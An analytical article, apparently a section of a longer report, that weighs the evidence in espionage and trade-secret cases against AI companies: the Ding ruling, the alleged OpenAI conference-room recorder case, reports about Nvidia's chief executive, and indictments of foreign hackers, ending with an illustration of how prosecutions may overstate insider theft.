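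The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* summarises the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China. Prosecutors only had to prove that he intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, which makes the acquittal more striking. A judge can overturn a verdict for insufficient evidence only if no rational jury could have reached it.

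Ding told a Chinese city government that his project would help China, so it is easy to see why the jury thought he knew a government would benefit. But anyone who wants Chinese public money has a reason to write that, including someone who cares only about his own company. Timing also weakens the application as evidence, a point that Daily Journal's *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) raises about the ruling. Ding did most of the copying between May 2022 and April 2023, well before he applied, although he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which fits a man working for himself at least as well as one backed by a government.

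Reuters reported that sentencing was due on 1 September. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding was appealing by October. On 19 October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. It used a 2023 law against people and companies that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law doesn't require a link to a foreign government, so the sanctions are consistent with the acquittal.

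### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room where executives met. He is presumed innocent, and no jury has heard the evidence.

Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reports that an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI used its models to study the device and work out who had planted it, then referred the case to the FBI. The company put Alfozan on leave and took his equipment. It agreed with the FBI when to fire him, to avoid disrupting the investigation, and fired him on the day of his arrest.

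The table is based on accounts of the complaint in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

| What the complaint alleges | What the defence might answer |
|---|---|
| Cameras showed him near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to use it | Passing a room is not entering it, and no camera covered the inside |
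| He used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met | Staff have ordinary reasons to look up rooms |
| Someone asked a chatbot how to build and encrypt a recorder | The account was his wife's, so prosecutors must show who typed |
| On 5 October he entered the room and looked behind the television | He was looking for something else |
| He left a bag containing his wallet, his ID and a similar recorder in another room | Owning a recorder does not prove that he planted one |

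The last two rows look the most damaging, and the defence would have to explain all five together. Forlini sees the defendant's return to the room as a breakdown in OpenAI's security. The breakdown may have been partly deliberate, since OpenAI had put a camera in the room after finding the recorder, and the footage became some of the best evidence. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* says the footage shows him planting the recorder, but OpenAI had already removed it by 5 October.

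Alfozan faces a single charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to prove whom the recordings were for, and the complaint does not identify an intended recipient. It does not charge him with stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

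Saudi Arabia came up when the court considered whether the engineer might flee. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) describes a filing in which prosecutors alleged that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate had also offered to help pay for his release. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* adds that, according to prosecutors, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October and the Saudi government had booked his family's flights. On 19 October, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held pending trial.

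These facts are better evidence that he might leave than that he was a spy. The Saudi consulate also paid $100,000 in bail for a student in Oregon whom prosecutors had charged with manslaughter, and the student fled in 2017, shortly before his trial. An offer to pay bail is a good reason to worry about flight, but a government may make one for a citizen who has nothing to do with espionage. A job offer from a country that is spending heavily on AI is also weak evidence of spying.

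On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, but did not decide whether Alfozan had planted the recorder. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). The next day prosecutors asked a federal judge to revoke the release, and the court scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

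The case against two former Twitter employees shows what prosecutors allege when they believe insiders spied for a foreign government. In a sworn affidavit (Wu, 2019), an FBI agent accused Ahmad Abouammo, Ali Alzabarah and a third man of acting in the United States as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. The affidavit described contacts with Saudi officials, payments, and searches of particular users' accounts, including those of critics of the Saudi government. A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah has never stood trial, because he flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him and put him on leave. His departure is probably the best argument for agreeing with the FBI on when to confront a suspect.

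### The Nvidia affair

In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials saw Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the target of a Chinese spy plot (quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Chief Seen As Target of Chinese Spy Plot*, 2026). *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (Moon, 2026) reports that officials said Huang had been romantically involved with a woman whom the agency had reportedly recruited. *Silicon Valley is 'a center for espionage,' former FBI agent warns* (Revell, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board is examining whether the relationship compromised any secrets.

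Officials did make the claim, and the board is investigating, but it is much less clear whether the woman was a spy or learned anything useful. There is no public sign of a criminal charge. If the agencies based their judgement on intercepted messages or a source in Beijing, prosecutors may never be able to use that evidence, however confident the agencies are. Prosecutors would also have to identify an offence, since a relationship with a company's chief executive is not a crime.

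### What an indictment of a foreign hacker proves

The United States has indicted officers of Russia's GRU and China's army, but they will probably never face an American jury. Legally, the indictments establish only that grand jurors found probable cause after hearing one side.

Indictments can be good evidence even without a trial, depending on what outsiders can check. The July 2018 indictment over the Democratic Party hacks named 12 GRU officers and their units. It alleged that on 15 June 2016 someone used a GRU-run server in Moscow to search for several English phrases, and that a few hours later the phrases appeared in the first blog post by "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a lone Romanian hacker. Anyone can read the post, but outsiders have only the government's word for the searches. Still, a government would take a bigger risk by inventing such a detailed claim than by falsely stating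 high confidence, because a leak or a later trial could expose the invention.

Prosecutors also take less risk when they indict a defendant they don't expect to appear in court, as the case of Concord Management shows. In February 2018 a grand jury indicted Concord, a Russian company, over an online campaign to influence the 2016 election. Concord unexpectedly hired American lawyers, pleaded not guilty and demanded the evidence. In March 2020, weeks before the trial, the Justice Department dropped the charges against the company, partly because it feared that a trial would expose sensitive information. The dismissal shows that an indictment can contain claims that the government won't defend in court, though it doesn't show that the accusation was false.

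Companies that belong to foreign states can be nearly as hard to try. In 2014, a California jury convicted Walter Liew, a consultant in the state, of economic espionage for selling DuPont's method of making a white pigment to companies in China's state-owned Pangang Group. He received a 15-year sentence. Intent to benefit a foreign state was easier to prove than in Ding's case because the buyer was state-owned. Prosecutors also charged Pangang but gave up in July 2026, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, and the court permanently dismissed the charges.

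An indictment is sometimes useful because the accused may travel to a country where they can be arrested. Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018, after he came to Belgium to meet an engineer from GE Aviation. GE had been helping the FBI, and the engineer's contact with Xu was by then part of the investigation. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, partly on evidence from his phones and their backups. His trial tested a claim of state espionage far more thoroughly than any indictment of an absent officer has.

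### Why insiders dominate the court record

Ding and Alfozan each worked for the alleged victim company and were in California, where the FBI could arrest them. Employers know their staff's names and have their badge records, laptops and camera footage, all of which prosecutors can show a jury without exposing an intelligence source. If a hacker is abroad, prosecutors may have only a username, and the evidence that identifies him may be secret.

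The court record can therefore badly distort the picture of who steals from AI developers. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders commit 10 thefts and foreign hackers commit 40. Companies notice half of the insiders' thefts, and prosecutors bring charges in 80% of those, which makes four cases. Companies notice a quarter of the hackers' thefts, and prosecutors bring charges in 10% of those, which makes one. Insiders would then account for 80% of the cases but only 20% of the thefts.

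The real proportions of insiders and outside hackers are unknown, and insiders may well be a large part of the problem. But a developer that based its security budget on how many of each are prosecuted could easily spend too much on monitoring its own staff and too little on keeping out hackers who will never stand trial.
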